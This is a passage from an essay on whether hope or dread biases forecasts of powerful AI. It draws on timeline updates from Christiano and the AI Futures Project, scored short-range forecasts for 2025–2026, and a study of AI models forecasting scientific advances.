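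Christiano has since been more direct about timing. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that AI will be able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. His timelines were much longer in 2023, when Patel described them as "relatively modest" in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

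He attributes the change to the speed of progress. In his second lecture, he argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him asking what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He also cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. In a year, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40%.

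The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also fears a takeover, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

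Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They then extrapolated from the new figure and other data in several ways, and got dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

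In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, as "scared, sad, and angry". Eli Lifland, whose median had moved from about 2030 to 2027, was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is worried too, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

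The project has also moved its dates later when progress was slower than expected. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said that things were going somewhat slower than expected and gave a date of "around 2030" (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*). By April 2026, he had moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier again (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

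These revisions suggest that the group responds to evidence, but they do not rule out a constant bias. A forecaster who always subtracts three years from the date the evidence supports will still choose a later date when progress slows and an earlier one when it speeds up.

### Other motives for an early date

People who do not want a technology can still have reasons to want an early forecast of it to be right. Engelmann and colleagues cite research in which people deceived themselves to protect their moral self-image, to think well of their own abilities, or to become more persuasive. Any of these motives could affect someone who fears AI.

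A person who has devoted her career to preventing an AI disaster may feel that her work matters more if the disaster is close. An early date also strengthens the case for the pause that Lifland and colleagues want. Infobae repeats a remark by the news site Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise funds and that urgency helps them, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. The research on persuasion suggests that people who set out to convince others may first convince themselves, though fundraisers could also exaggerate without believing what they say.

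Belonging to a group could have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Someone whose friends all expect powerful AI by 2028 may find it awkward to say 2045, and someone in a university department where everyone considers 2028 absurd may give a later date for the same reason.

The AI Futures Project might also want vindication. It became known for the scenario *AI 2027*, and the full title of its November update says that the "intelligence explosion" will happen in 2027 "after all". People ridiculed over a date could easily return to it too quickly. However, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note to *AI 2027* that 2027 was only their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo then publicly gave a later date, around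 2030, less than a year after the scenario appeared. If he had mainly wanted vindication, he would probably have waited longer.

Some forecasters who fear AI also have high hopes for it. Kokotajlo said in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want the growth and abundance. This hope gives him little reason to expect AI early, because he thinks the benefits depend on making it safe first. His group's plan would pause frontier development for a couple of years.

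Forecasters who worry about AI can seem to expect it sooner than others do, even when both groups hold the same views. People preparing for dangerous AI need to know how soon it could plausibly arrive, so they may talk about the year by which they see a 10% chance of it. If everyone else talks about the year by which they see a 50% chance, the worried forecasters will name earlier dates.

### Dread as a reason for late dates

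Dread can also make people expect AI later than the evidence warrants. In the experiments with shocks and lost money, participants tended to miss signs of the outcome they feared. Engelmann and colleagues also note that, outside the laboratory, people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, tend to be optimistic before they take a genetic test but are reluctant to take it. A wish for comfort would produce such optimism, but there may be other causes, since the risk was not assigned at random.

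A late date for AI offers similar comfort. Someone who cannot bear the thought of losing her children to AI in 2029 can decide that AI is fifty years away, without having to find an argument that it will be safe. Then she no longer has to decide what to do about it. She may not notice that she is doing this, because there are respectable arguments for late dates and she only has to find them a little more convincing than she otherwise would.

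This makes Christiano and the AI Futures Project weaker counterexamples to wishful thinking than they first appear. Suppose 100 people would all dread powerful AI, and their evidence supports a date of 2030. Sixty persuade themselves that it won't come until 2060, and stop worrying. A researcher who looks for people who fear early AI will find only the other forty, whose dates show no sign of wishful thinking. But dread has moved the average forecast of all 100 people to 2048, 18 years later than their evidence supports.

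The fearful forecasters show that people can predict that AI will arrive early without wanting it to. Their dates are also close to those of people with very different hopes. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Shared evidence or shared social circles would explain that agreement more easily than the two groups' hopes would.

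### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have now come due. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18 months.

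Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts.

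Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and would not reach 97% until 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The forecasters in a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did better on that test. The review covered 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts, and the group was unusually worried. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

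| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
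| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

If fear or a wish for vindication had greatly inflated these forecasters' expectations of AI, most outcomes should have fallen short of their forecasts. Only the software test result and the level of public concern did. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance of happening.

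Of these forecasts, the one for public concern about AI looks most like wishful thinking. The median forecast was about three times the true figure, and people who worry about AI generally want others to take the danger seriously. But nobody asked these forecasters what they wanted, and Epoch AI suspects that many of them just picked a small round number.

Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the slight advantage of those with later timelines could easily be due to chance.

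### How a late forecast can still be wishful

These results are evidence against most forecasters sharing a large bias towards early dates. If hope had led superforecasters, experts and the public to overestimate the speed of AI progress, they should have predicted advances earlier than they happened, unless some other error outweighed that bias.

The forecasts also contained other errors. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady trend, a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% can go from 10% to 20% in about the same time, but he had been expecting something more like a rise from 10% to 12%. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review started from an outdated revenue figure in the survey, $4.7 billion, when the true one was about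 $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

Errors like these can hide wishful thinking. Suppose a forecaster misjudges the trend and would predict a FrontierMath score of 20% if she were dispassionate, but her enthusiasm raises her forecast to 32%. When the score turns out to be 94%, she looks much too pessimistic, even though wishful thinking added 12 points to her forecast. Those points also made her forecast more accurate, just as Vera's wish made hers more accurate when uploading arrived in 2056.

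Comparing the groups could reveal wishful thinking that is hard to see in the error they share. The company leaders have the most to gain from rapid progress, and they gave the most optimistic forecasts, but this might also be because they know about unreleased systems and have investors to impress. Wishful thinking explains the other groups' forecasts less well. In spring 2026 the superforecasters on the panel were more likely than the experts to expect AI to be good for the United States, yet in Todd's comparison superforecasters had underestimated progress more.

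The late errors are also weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. AI progress sped up after 2024, and that one surprise could have made almost every forecast too low. If progress had stalled instead, the same people with the same hopes would have looked far too optimistic.

Forecasts for more distant dates can so far be shown to be too late, but not too early. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, which would make that forecast about 28 years too late. If AI were still nowhere near a solution, nobody could show that the forecast was too early until 2054.

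Some forecasts about AI have already proved too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about AI's dangers, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that he now calls this "way early". He had not foreseen that hospitals would do more scans as they became cheaper, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients. Like the specialists in Tichy's Delphi surveys, he underestimated the obstacles that keep a working technology from changing an industry.

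Good scores over one or two years are also weak evidence about whether the wish to survive biases forecasts. Vera gains no years of life if AI does well on a mathematics test in 2026, so she could forecast the test impartially and still be wishful about uploading. Sarma and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to vague questions about events decades away.

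### AI models as forecasters

AI models can also make forecasts, and they have no lifespan for a technology to extend. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. For one kind of question, the models had to predict whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. These questions covered both real advances and altered versions that had not happened. The researchers judged each model on advances that came after its training data ended.

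GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 leaned towards "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and most of the others leaned towards "no". None did much better than guessing, and always answering "no" would have beaten them all, with 57% correct. In one example, GPT-5.4 answered "no" when asked whether a study would find a way to strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. The study did find one. GPT-5.4 also answered "yes" to the altered version, which was false.

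The tilt of GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 cannot have come from a stake in their own survival, since they gain nothing if a painkiller study succeeds. They might have picked up some human optimism from their training text. But the other models also learned from human writing and mostly leaned the other way, so differences in training probably matter too. The two models may also simply tend to answer "yes".

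When Wu and colleagues asked for dates, all six models' forecasts were too late, with median errors ranging from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 predicted the painkiller finding for November 2029, almost four years after it appeared. The two models that leaned towards "yes" therefore looked optimistic on yes-or-no questions but pessimistic about dates.

At least part of the lateness could come from how the researchers chose the questions, because they asked for dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose an unbiased forecaster considers 100 possible advances, each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, and gives each a median of five years. After two years, about 20 will have arrived, taking one year on average. If only those 20 are scored, her forecasts will seem four years too late on average, although she was right about the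 100 as a whole.

Human forecasters may also have a habit of answering "yes", and in a survey that habit could look like hope. Irwin's card experiment avoided this problem, because a student who always answered "yes" would have done so equally often for the winning and losing packs.
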